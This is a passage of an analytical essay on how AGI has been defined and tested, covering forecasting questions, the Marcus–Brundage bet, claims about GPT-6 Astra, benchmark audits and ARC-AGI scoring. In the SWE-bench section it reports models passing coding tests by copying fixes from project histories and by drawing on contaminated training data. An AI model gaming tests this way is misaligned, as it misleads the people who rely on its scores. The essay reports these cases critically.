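| Turing test | Reliably passing a test of the kind that would have won the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for text chatbots that nobody ever won | Disputed |
| Winograd schemas | 90% on a robust set such as WinoGrande | Probably met |
| SAT mathematics | The 75th percentile of students (600 points in 2016), working from images of the exam pages | Met |
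| Montezuma's Revenge | Learning this Atari game from the screen and standard controls, and exploring all 24 rooms, in the equivalent of under 100 hours of play | Not shown within the limit |

Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that Mollick considered every task except the Atari game complete by February 2026. He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT. At least two of these credits are too generous. GPT-3's developers reported only about 78% on WinoGrande, although current models would presumably exceed 90%. Metaculus administrators have also interpreted the Loebner criterion as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, because judges in the actual contests had asked the chatbots Winograd schemas, but Jones and Bergen's interrogators mostly made small talk. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing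 test)* (2023) had already identified this criterion as the hardest of the four, since it is the only one in which someone is trying to make the machine fail.

Mollick's list also names three different models, while the question requires a single system to do everything. That requirement matters because, by the late 2010s, specialised programs could explore the Atari game's first level, but they needed far more than 100 hours of practice and couldn't have answered an SAT question. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, which also uses unfamiliar games without instructions, suggest that the remaining criterion may be unmet mainly because no one has run the test.

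Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) is considerably more demanding:

| First general AI system | What counts as a pass | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Two hours of text, images and audio, with judges told to ask hard questions and unmask the machine | Apparently untried |
| Model car | Assembling a 1:8 scale Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent, from instructions written for people | Apparently untried |
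| Question answering | An average of 90% on a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects | Met |
| Coding | 90% on the interview-level problems of a 2021 benchmark, counting only the first answer | Probably within reach, though developers now report newer tests |

These criteria have changed. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another forecasting site, also requires at least 75% in each of the 57 subjects. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* preserves a copy from March 2026 that requires only the average score. The per-subject minimum was severe, because one subject with a faulty answer key could have disqualified every system. Dropping it makes the test easier and changes what passing means, from being good at everything to being good on average.

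In both questions, "unified" means that the system can discuss its own work. In the harder one, it should be able to explain its reasoning on a test question, or report its progress and name the parts while it builds the car. This requirement is meant to exclude a set of specialised programs joined together. That distinction was clear in 2020, but it is less clear for a language model that sends instructions to a separate program controlling a robot arm, since the model could discuss the gearbox while the other program fits it.

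The administrators have a good deal of discretion. A single Turing test is enough if they consider it "well-designed", and the question gives no pass mark. A related Metaculus question requires at least half the judges to rate the machine as more human than at least a fifth of the human participants. With five people and one machine, the machine can pass even if half the judges correctly identify it as the impostor, which is three times the share expected from guessing. A stricter administrator might fail a machine with the same result.

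The harder question can be settled by a demonstration, by a vote of its author and two AI experts, or by a "confident credible statement" from the developers that an existing system meets the criteria. OpenAI could therefore have settled it without testing anything in public. Brockman's remarks about Astra don't settle it because he said nothing about model cars.

In June 2026, Metaculus showed median forecasts of 23 June 2028 for weakly general AI and February 2033 for the first general AI system. An earlier median for the weaker question was 14 October 2026, and the median for the harder one was April 2030 in February 2025. Both forecasts moved later even though AI systems improved greatly in the meantime. Perhaps forecasters have realised that they are partly predicting when somebody will arrange a proper Loebner-style test or have an AI system assemble a model Ferrari, and that AI companies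 have little reason to do either soon.

### Ten tasks and a bet

In December 2024, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of current AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on a longer list, of ten tasks. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they bet on whether AI would be able to do eight of them by then. Marcus would give $2,000 to charity if it could, and Brundage would give $20,000 if it couldn't. They agreed that doing eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI.

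| Level | Task |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and explain its plot and characters |
| Ordinary adult | Do the same for a new novel, going beyond the literal text |
| Ordinary adult | Write short biographies and obituaries of New York Times quality without inventing facts |
| Ordinary adult | Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it |
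| Expert | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases |
| Expert | Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert |
| The most proficient people | Write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, fiction and non-fiction |
| The most proficient people | Write screenplays worthy of an Oscar |
| The most proficient people | Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize |
| The most proficient people | Convert mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can verify |

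Marcus and Brundage considered several conditions that the older proposals leave out. The tasks should not need ten completely separate systems, but some tailoring is allowed, since people also prepare before they write a screenplay. The suggested limit is about a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks per task. The judges, whom the two men choose together, may take months and consult anyone. They may even credit a task that no system has attempted if they think it was technically feasible, so a lack of commercial interest shouldn't decide the bet. This rule removes one problem with the Metaculus questions but makes the judges guess more.

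The last task was narrowed after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns. It now covers only proofs that rely on results already in the libraries of formal mathematics, or that build on them with little extra reading. A system would have to convert all 20 papers it is given. By the calculation used earlier for 300 tasks, a perfect score on 20 would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%. Most of the other tasks set no numerical threshold, and the panel decides what "reliably" and "Pulitzer-caliber" mean.

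The panel hasn't ruled yet. A post in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI* quotes Marcus as writing, after Astra's launch, that no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks as far as he knew. A news summary, *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*, says he credited Astra with one or two. The quotation is better evidence of his view than the summary, but he is a party to the bet, and nobody seems to have tested Astra on the ten tasks under the agreed conditions. In early 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. Linked forecasts on the same page gave a 99% chance that AI would be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions about it before 2030, and 90% for converting proofs. The forecasters apparently expected AI to succeed at several tasks, but not the eight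 Brundage needs.

The eight-of-ten rule makes this bet a strange test of AGI. Only seven tasks remain without the books, the screenplays and the scientific discoveries, so a system can't win the bet for Brundage unless it reaches the level of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel in at least one of those three. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, presents the list as spelling out what a "well-educated adult" can do and gives an Oscar-calibre screenplay as an example, though very few well-educated adults have written one. Eight out of ten would be strong evidence of general ability, as both men say, but a system that scored only six could already have matched most people at most mental work.

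### September 2026

Brockman and Huang did not appeal to any of these tests when they said that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra. According to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Brockman said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" and stressed how fast Astra could work through spreadsheets, forms and web pages. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI didn't repeat this as a formal claim in its launch materials.

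Roytburg recalls that in March, Huang defined AGI on Lex Fridman's podcast as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, and said that it had been achieved. Huang's September post didn't mention that test. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that Astra could build such a company in theory, but that this remains "a hypothetical" until someone sees an AI do it. Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to announce AGI. Huang did, because Nvidia sells the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra. That incentive doesn't show that he was wrong, but it is a reason to ask for the evidence.

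A week after the launch, AGI Society compared Astra's results with a long list of proposed tests and found "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI" among them. Its entry for Astra on Turing's game is "Prior GPT evidence", which means the result comes from an earlier OpenAI model. It gives the same entry for the Lovelace test, which requires a system to create something its designers can't account for. The direct evidence on Astra is mainly from benchmarks, including ARC-AGI-3 and the mathematics, computer-use and office tests that OpenAI reported. AGI Society says nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some of the other proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

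Earlier results are a reasonable guide to what a newer model can do, but they don't establish it. GPT-4.5 passed Turing's test with a persona that researchers had selected after trying several, and Astra might need a different one. A model can also be wrongly credited with the work of a more capable one. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society notes that a more capable internal model produced the proof, while Astra translated it into formal language and verified it. If the proof survives scrutiny, Astra's work would bear on the last of the Marcus–Brundage tasks, but the internal model would deserve credit for the discovery.

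Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. If AGI means matching *all* human cognitive abilities, one such failure is enough to show that Astra isn't AGI. But if the search for failures has no agreed end, no system can ever pass. A fairer test would set the search time in advance and count only tasks that nearly all eight-year-olds can do under the same conditions.

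One consultancy, Forrester, did test Astra against a definition of AGI it had already published, and concluded that AGI had arrived. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* applies Forrester's August 2025 definition, which requires a system to teach itself new skills, collaborate and build its own software tools. Astra wrote new code libraries while playing ARC-AGI-3 and learned during each game, although Forrester concedes that the learning "dies with the run". Forrester finds Astra's collaboration weaker still, and says that Astra only just clears two of the three thresholds.

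Forrester deserves some credit for committing to criteria before the result. However, its first stage of AGI needs to be effective only "within a specific domain under close supervision". That is far from roughly human ability across most cognitive tasks, and by most other definitions such a system would be a useful assistant. Forrester and its critics could agree on everything Astra did and still disagree about whether to call it AGI.

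### Moving goalposts

Forrester accuses independent critics of moving the goalposts by pushing the definition of AGI towards superintelligence "instead of just calling it". Its main example is Marcus, who helped to write a definition based on a well-educated adult but answered Huang with the list of tasks from his bet. The dates partly favour Marcus, since he made the bet in December 2024, before the October 2025 definition, and didn't invent harder tasks after seeing Astra. But Forrester is right that the tasks are harder, because most people who meet the definition would lose the bet.

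The wider charge has a longer history. For decades, the popular picture of human-level AI was a machine that could pass the Turing test, but when one finally did, hardly anyone changed their mind about whether AI had reached that level. Programs also succeeded on the Winograd schemas, again without persuading many people. The designers of the schemas wanted questions that a program couldn't answer using statistics from large collections of text, but OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* notes that statistics were "far more successful than anticipated". If critics respond to every success by saying that the task never needed intelligence, no success could persuade them.

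The critics reply that the tasks were only proxies. Handling pronouns mattered because people thought a system that could do it would probably understand a great deal else. In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus say that claims of AGI confuse benchmark performance with the real-world flexibility that the term was always about.

A test used as a proxy for AGI can lose its value once people learn that systems can pass it in an easier way, without general intelligence, even if the definition of AGI stays the same. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that 95% of generally intelligent systems would pass a test and only 1% of other systems would. A pass then multiplies the odds that a system is general by 95. If it turns out that half of the other systems can also pass, a pass multiplies the odds by only 1.9.

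This reply can become circular. A critic may say that GPT-4.5 isn't general, conclude from its success that systems without general intelligence can pass Turing's test, and then dismiss the success. To avoid this, she needs separate evidence that the system lacks general ability. There was plenty for GPT-4.5, since nobody could have left it unsupervised to do an ordinary afternoon's office work. Such evidence is harder to find for Astra. Basil Halperin, an economist who told Roytburg that AGI had "absolutely" not been achieved, described having to supervise a model for three hours while it successfully moved his old playlists to Spotify. But that model was GPT-5.6, Astra's predecessor, so his story, like the Turing result that AGI Society borrowed, is evidence about an earlier model.

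It also matters whether an objection to a test was made before a machine passed it. Philosophers were arguing by 1964 that Turing's test might be too easy because people are poor judges, so critics who say this about GPT-4.5 didn't invent the objection to dismiss its result. Someone who had accepted the test until a machine passed it would have more to explain, as would an enthusiast who abandoned a standard. In March, Huang used a checkable standard, the billion-dollar company, and he has not said why he stopped using it.

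## What a benchmark score shows about general ability

Most of the direct evidence on GPT-6 Astra comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark score directly shows only how many of those tasks a system got right in one set-up. People who cite scores in arguments about AGI use them as evidence of broader abilities, such as reasoning or coping with unfamiliar situations. Whether a score supports such a claim depends on the benchmark's construct validity, the degree to which it measures the ability people say it measures.

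A vocabulary test can be a good measure of how much children read, because they pick up most rare words from books. If a child's parents drill her on the words in the test, her score goes up but no longer shows how much she reads. Exams for people rely on many such facts about how people learn, and these facts may not hold for a machine. An article from the University of Sydney (2026) points out that a model's good exam result doesn't show that it can counsel a nervous legal client. The article also says that for AI such a test measures only performance on the test itself. That seems too strong, since a model that passes will usually do well on similar questions too, but how far its ability extends beyond them is an open question.

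Benchmark names add to the confusion. Developers call them "Reading Comprehension" or "Visual Commonsense Reasoning", so a report that AI has beaten people at one sounds like a claim about reading or common sense. The essay *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* objects to the headline in its own title for this reason.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, searched 46,114 papers from leading AI conferences and found 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. Twenty-nine experts then recorded how each benchmark worked and what its developers claimed for it.

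| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines the ability it is meant to test | 78% |
| Gives evidence of construct validity | 53% |
| Compares models with a human baseline | 32% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Among the benchmarks that came with a definition of what they measured, nearly half measured a concept whose meaning is disputed. Any benchmark for AGI would do the same.

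About 38% of the benchmarks reused questions from human exams or other existing sources, which can introduce hidden limits. For example, a maths exam that bans calculators uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's score on that exam doesn't predict how it will do with large, awkward numbers, which are difficult for language models.

A test can also support one claim better than another. GSM8K is a popular set of school maths problems. Bean and colleagues consider it a generally valid measure of performance on school maths, but they are less sure that it measures logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic. When other researchers wrote new problems of the same kind, models did significantly worse, probably because the original problems were in the training data.

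The percentages in the review are somewhat rough because two reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately often. It also leaves out benchmarks that companies and foundations publish outside academic conferences, including some that people cite most in arguments about AGI.

### Two coding tests that OpenAI gave up

SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a report and the code from before the repair, and has to write a fix. The fix counts if it passes hidden tests from the original programmers' repair. In 2024 OpenAI had experts review 1,699 of the problems and kept 500 that seemed sound, under the name SWE-bench Verified. Scores on it became a standard part of model launches.

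In the six months to early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models' limitations explained the remaining failures. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found that 59.4% of the problems had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve, however good the programmer.

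Most of these problems had tests that were too strict. In one case the tests call a function named `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the bug report, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. Other tests check for work that nobody requested. One problem describes a single bug, but the original programmers fixed three at once and the tests cover all three.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the hard problems that OpenAI singled out. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, so a system without inside knowledge would struggle to score much above 84%. The best models were already within a few points of that score.

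Some models already knew details of the test problems or their fixes. Contamination occurs when a system's training data contains test items or close copies of them, and it is hard to avoid when the bug reports and their fixes are on the public web. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one, its written reasoning referred to a later release of the software, which included the parameter that the hidden tests required. OpenAI also used GPT-5 to question models from three companies. Given only a problem's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash recited details of the description and the official fix.

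Faulty items lower scores and contamination raises them, so a score affected by both can look reasonable. Contamination can also help a model pass faulty items, because a model trained on the official fix can reproduce the function name the tests expect.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation about five months later. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best pass rate on the test's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. AI agents, with a human check, classed 27.4% of the tasks as broken, and engineers classed 34.1% as broken in a separate review. At most 73% of the tasks were therefore sound, and perhaps only 66%, so at least 8 points of the best score, and perhaps at least 14, must have come from broken tasks.

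Some of those passes may have come from lax tests that accepted incomplete fixes, and others from shortcuts. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

Neither audit shows that the models are bad at programming. They may have improved a great deal over those eight months, but the 57-point rise is a poor measure of how much.

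### Chollet's argument that skill can be bought

Even a benchmark with no leaks or faulty items could mislead people about general ability. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that developers can give a system as much skill at a task as they like by supplying enough training data or building in enough knowledge. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, using a general ability that she could also have used to learn accountancy, so her skill is evidence about what else she could learn. A chess program's skill may come from its programmers or from millions of practice games, in which case it is very little evidence of ability at anything except chess.

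Chollet concludes that skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is to learn many different new tasks. He can therefore answer the charge of moving goalposts by arguing that when a program does something clever, the intelligence belongs to the researchers who built it.

Chollet's measure of learning efficiency accounts for what a system knew at the start, how much experience it needed and how different the new tasks were from the old. Suppose one system learns an unfamiliar card game in ten hands and another reaches the same standard after ten million. An ordinary benchmark would give them equal scores. Chollet's measure would rate the first far higher, unless its makers had built in knowledge of card games.

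The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence but doubts that it is the whole of intelligence. An old judge may learn new things slowly and still have excellent judgement. A more practical worry for testing AGI is that any test of learning must use particular material. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a benchmark built around one class of abstract puzzle may measure aptitude for those puzzles.

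### From coloured grids to games

Chollet's own benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and in every pair the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be that all the objects fall to the bottom. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Solving the puzzles requires basic notions such as objects, counting and symmetry, but no language or factual knowledge.

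AI systems did poorly on this test for years. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best scores were still around 34% in early 2024, after developers had scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold. At the end of that year, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% at about $200 per puzzle and 88% at about $20,000 per puzzle. By then the test had known weaknesses. Together, the entries in the 2020 competition, mostly brute-force searches through possible programs, had solved 49% of the hidden puzzles. The organisers had also used the same 100 hidden puzzles in four competitions and released about 10,000 scores on them, and competitors could learn a little about the puzzles from each score.

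ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, kept the format but combined several rules in each puzzle. In one, the test-taker has to crop the picture to a frame, resize the shapes and fit each into a hole of the same shape. The designers tried candidate puzzles on 407 people and kept only those that at least two people solved. On average, people got 66% of the test grids they attempted. The public version of o3 scored 53% on the original test and 3% on ARC-AGI-2. Harder puzzles would lower anyone's score, but the size of the drop suggests the 53% overstated o3's general ability to work out rules from examples.

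The third version replaced puzzles with games without instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced it, describes a screen of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing happens between moves. Each game starts with an easy level, and later levels combine what the player learned earlier. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They also rejected levels that random play could win more than once in 10,000 tries.

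ARC Prize tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public, with ten people attempting each game for up to half an hour. A game qualified if at least two of the ten completed every level on their first attempt. When ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that every game met this standard. This doesn't imply that any one person could solve them all, or that most people could solve any particular game.

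### Counting moves

ARC-AGI-3 scores follow Chollet's definition by measuring efficiency. For each level, the organisers take the people who completed it and find the median number of moves, h. A system that completes the level in a moves gets

S = (h / a)²

up to a maximum of 115%. If the median player took 10 moves, a system that took 20 gets 25% and one that took 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. A game's score can't exceed the share belonging to the levels the system finished, and the overall score is the average across games.

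A system that completes all five levels but always needs twice as many moves as the median player scores 25% on this scale. A system that plays the first three levels at the median pace but can never finish the fourth scores 40%. The system that can finish the game therefore gets the lower score. The scale squares the ratio of the median player's moves to the system's in order to penalise blind trial and error. A score of 40% doesn't mean that a system solved 40% of the games.

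The baseline also leaves out everyone who failed the level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's gameplay logs that the average tester would have scored 48%. If that is about right, a score of 100% matches a typical successful player's, and a typical person scores about half that.

ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency only by the number of moves. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that reasoning and computation don't count, so a system may think for as long as it likes before making a move. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* puts the cost of Astra's best run at $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. Human testers cost about $13 per attempted game before bonuses. A system can therefore be more efficient than people on this test while costing far more.

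### The results up to September 2026

| Date | Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | o3 | 3% |
| 2025 competition | ARC-AGI-2 | NVARC, a small model from an Nvidia team | 24% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-6 Astra | 95% (OpenAI's figure) |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 3 September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
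| 3 September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, provider adapter | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% |

The 95% on ARC-AGI-2 is probably the least informative of the high scores. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper says the benchmark's developers believe leading models had overfitted to both earlier tests, intentionally or not. Models receive the puzzles as grids of numbers that stand for colours. In one check, Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, though the prompt had not mentioned the test or the colours. The model had presumably seen a lot of ARC material in training.

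A model need not have seen the hidden puzzles. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the solutions, and repeat this millions of times. The hidden puzzles would then be new to the model but similar to ones it had trained on. Chollet had described this way of gaining skill in 2019, and it had now apparently worked on a test he designed to prevent it. The hidden games in ARC-AGI-3 differ considerably from the 25 public ones by design, which should make this method harder to use.

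People also disagree about what the early scores below 1% measured. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that success at the games depends more on perception than on planning. If so, the early models may have been better at exploring and planning than their scores suggested, but bad at reading a picture made of numbers. The ARC-AGI-3 paper rejects this explanation. In a version of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% with the same frames when it used a harness from Duke University. But the harness let the model run Python code on the frames, which could have made them easier to read, so the experiment doesn't rule out a problem with perception.

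### Which harness is fair

The provider adapter lets Astra keep its private reasoning from one move to the next. With the standard harness, Astra keeps only its visible replies, in which it can leave itself notes. OpenAI found that the version of the harness it examined in July also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The adapter instead summarises long histories, which OpenAI calls compaction. These two changes had already raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as much output.

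ARC Prize defends the standard harness mainly because it gives every company's model the same conditions. It also thinks a future AGI should be able to manage by deciding for itself what to write down. Earlier experience had made ARC Prize suspicious of harnesses in general. The Duke harness that worked so well in one game left Opus 4.6 at 0% in another, which suggests that its designers had supplied a strategy for certain games without making the model better at unfamiliar ones.

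That objection is much weaker against the provider adapter. OpenAI uses the same two features in its ordinary products, and the adapter worked across all 55 hidden games. The human testers could also remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. A person who forgot all her reasoning after each move and had only her notes would surely have done worse. The 99.9% score therefore seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, and the 62.7% score for comparing it with other companies' models.

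Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, against 35.2% with the standard harness. At that setting there should be little or no private reasoning to preserve. Compaction may account for most of the gain, but the published scores for Astra don't separate its effect from that of preserving reasoning.

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that these scores come from two different tests, and admits that TNW's own launch coverage made the same comparison. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase.

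### Why ARC Prize did not call it AGI

The ARC-AGI-3 paper says a system beats the test when it matches human efficiency on games it sees for the first time. Astra did so on the 55 hidden games open to outside models. The organisers reserve another 55 for their competition. In a run that scored 98.6%, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI learned to finish the games. It now says that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people.

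OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the model "saturates" the test, meaning scores are so high that the test can no longer separate the best systems. ARC Prize agrees that Astra passed the test, but it defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The test's games cover a small part of that. Their rules are fixed, the same move always has the same effect, and every level has a definite end, none of which is true of running a school.

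ARC Prize also says it made clear at the test's launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Its tests use tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. Failing such a test shows a gap between the system's abilities and people's. Passing shows only that this particular gap has closed, so no version of ARC-AGI could establish that a system is AGI. That claim would become more plausible if designers kept looking for such gaps and stopped finding them.

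Astra's result is still evidence about general ability. The March paper argued that AI models reason well only in domains where they already have enough knowledge and can get exact feedback on their answers. A model that learns unfamiliar games without instructions, in fewer moves than most successful players, is hard to reconcile with that claim. The main way to defend the claim would be to show that Astra had trained on many similar games, which can't be determined from the score.

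### The exchange in Nature

In February 2026, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued in *Nature* that AI had already reached human-level intelligence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" some artificial systems are now generally intelligent.

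According to Johnson, writing for the University of California, they base this on accumulated evidence rather than a single decisive test. The lowest tier of evidence is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier includes gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The top tier is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. They say leading language models have reached the first two tiers.

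Their argument has three premises. The first is that general intelligence requires neither superhuman ability nor many features of human thought. The second is that people should judge machines on the kind of evidence they accept about each other. The third is that current models have supplied enough of that evidence. People credit a neighbour with general intelligence without requiring a Nobel Prize, so it would be unfair to require one of a machine.

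The weakest premise is probably that the same kind of evidence works for machines as for people. If Chollet is right, an olympiad medal is stronger evidence of general ability when a teenager wins it, because she must have learned the mathematics from a tiny fraction of the examples a model sees. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) adds that the four writers slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". If AGI means roughly human ability across most or all cognitive tasks, a system could have fairly general intelligence without being AGI.

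Quattrociocchi and colleagues replied in *Nature* that benchmark success is not general intelligence because, in their view, AGI has always meant flexibility in new situations. They argue that benchmarks isolate narrow skills and that developers can train systems to do well on them. For example, they cite medical models that stayed accurate when key information was missing but became unreliable after minor changes to the questions. This suggests that the models were using shortcuts, since a model that answers correctly without the information can't be relying on it.

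They also assume that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In 1964, researchers trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them, and the birds could do this even with photographs they hadn't seen before. Few would conclude that the pigeons could reason about people. In a more recent experiment, language models often gave news sources the same reliability ratings as human judges. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgement, while the models still gave confident answers.

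They also say current systems lack lasting goals, struggle with long tasks and depend on people to set up and correct their work. Finally, they cite economic evidence, including an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years.

Some parts of this reply are stronger than others. The word AGI never had a single original meaning, since Gubrud used it in 1997 for machines that could replace people at industrial and military work. The productivity figure is a forecast that depends on how quickly firms adopt AI as well as on what AI can do. The pigeon example is a good reason to test more widely, but it doesn't show that behaviour is the wrong kind of evidence. Quattrociocchi and colleagues themselves rely on Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, which depends only on what an agent achieves, not how. The experiment on news sources is more persuasive because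 the difference between models and people appeared in their behaviour once the researchers looked at uncertain cases.

Since Chen's group doesn't require perfection, an occasional absurd mistake shouldn't change their minds. Their case would weaken if models that passed the expert tier regularly failed slightly altered versions of the problems, or lacked whole kinds of ability that nearly all adults have. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus should reconsider if a system, without people setting up each step, worked for weeks in an unfamiliar setting, corrected its own mistakes and accurately signaled its uncertainty. Astra's performance on new games is relevant to their demand for flexibility, but the games are too short and tidy to meet their other demands.

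Researchers could test both sides' claims by taking professional tasks that a model already does well, changing each one in ways that a competent person would handle, and giving the new versions to the model and to people in that profession. If the model's success rate fell no further than theirs, training for the test would be a much less plausible explanation for its original scores. A much larger fall would suggest that the same score shows less about the model's ability than about a person's.

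## Comparing a system with people and combining the results

Nearly every definition of AGI refers to human ability, but people differ so much that a system can be much better than one group and much worse than another at the same task. Working professionals, for example, are much harder for a model to match than people recruited through an advertisement.

### Which people set the standard

Suppose one adult in twenty can translate a Portuguese contract into English, and a system does it better than a tenth of them. The system also outperforms everyone who can't translate the contract, so it beats 95.5% of adults but only 10% of translators. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, argues that beating randomly chosen people isn't very interesting, because employers hire people who specialise in the work.

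Three well-known frameworks compare AI systems with different groups of people. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024) compares a system with adults who are skilled at the task. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares it with "a well-educated adult". Burnell and colleagues use a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school.

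"Skilled adults" is a stricter standard than it sounds, because the comparison group changes with every task. The system has to match the median translator at translating and the median accountant at accounts. Nobody can do that in every field, so a system that did it on nearly every task would have a broader range of skills than any human. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid this by excluding the combined knowledge of all educated people. But many graduates would still fall short of their "well-educated adult", because they say that a perfect score represents someone who has mastered everything they test, including calculus, the shape of the sulphur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of Iran's Guardian Council.

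The choice of group matters much less for everyday abilities. Almost any adult can remember what a colleague asked for yesterday, so a system that can't will do badly against all three groups. Todd thought the models of early 2026 were still worse than almost everyone at running a project for more than a couple of days, learning from long experience and knowing how sure to be of an answer. If AGI requires every cognitive ability, weaknesses like these rule a system out whichever group it is compared with, but if AGI requires only most abilities, the choice of group can affect whether a system qualifies.

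A reader of Todd's essay objected that human ability also changes. A mathematician can do far more with pencil and paper than without, and more still with mathematical software. Burnell and colleagues' rule that people and systems must have the same tools makes the comparison fair, but choosing different tools could still reverse the result.

### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues rate a system on performance and on generality. Their performance scale starts at "No AI" and ends at "Superhuman", which means outperforming everyone. Four levels lie between:

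| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |

According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the scheme is based on the principles that examiners should judge what a system can do, regardless of how it works or whether anyone has deployed it, and should choose tasks that matter outside the laboratory.

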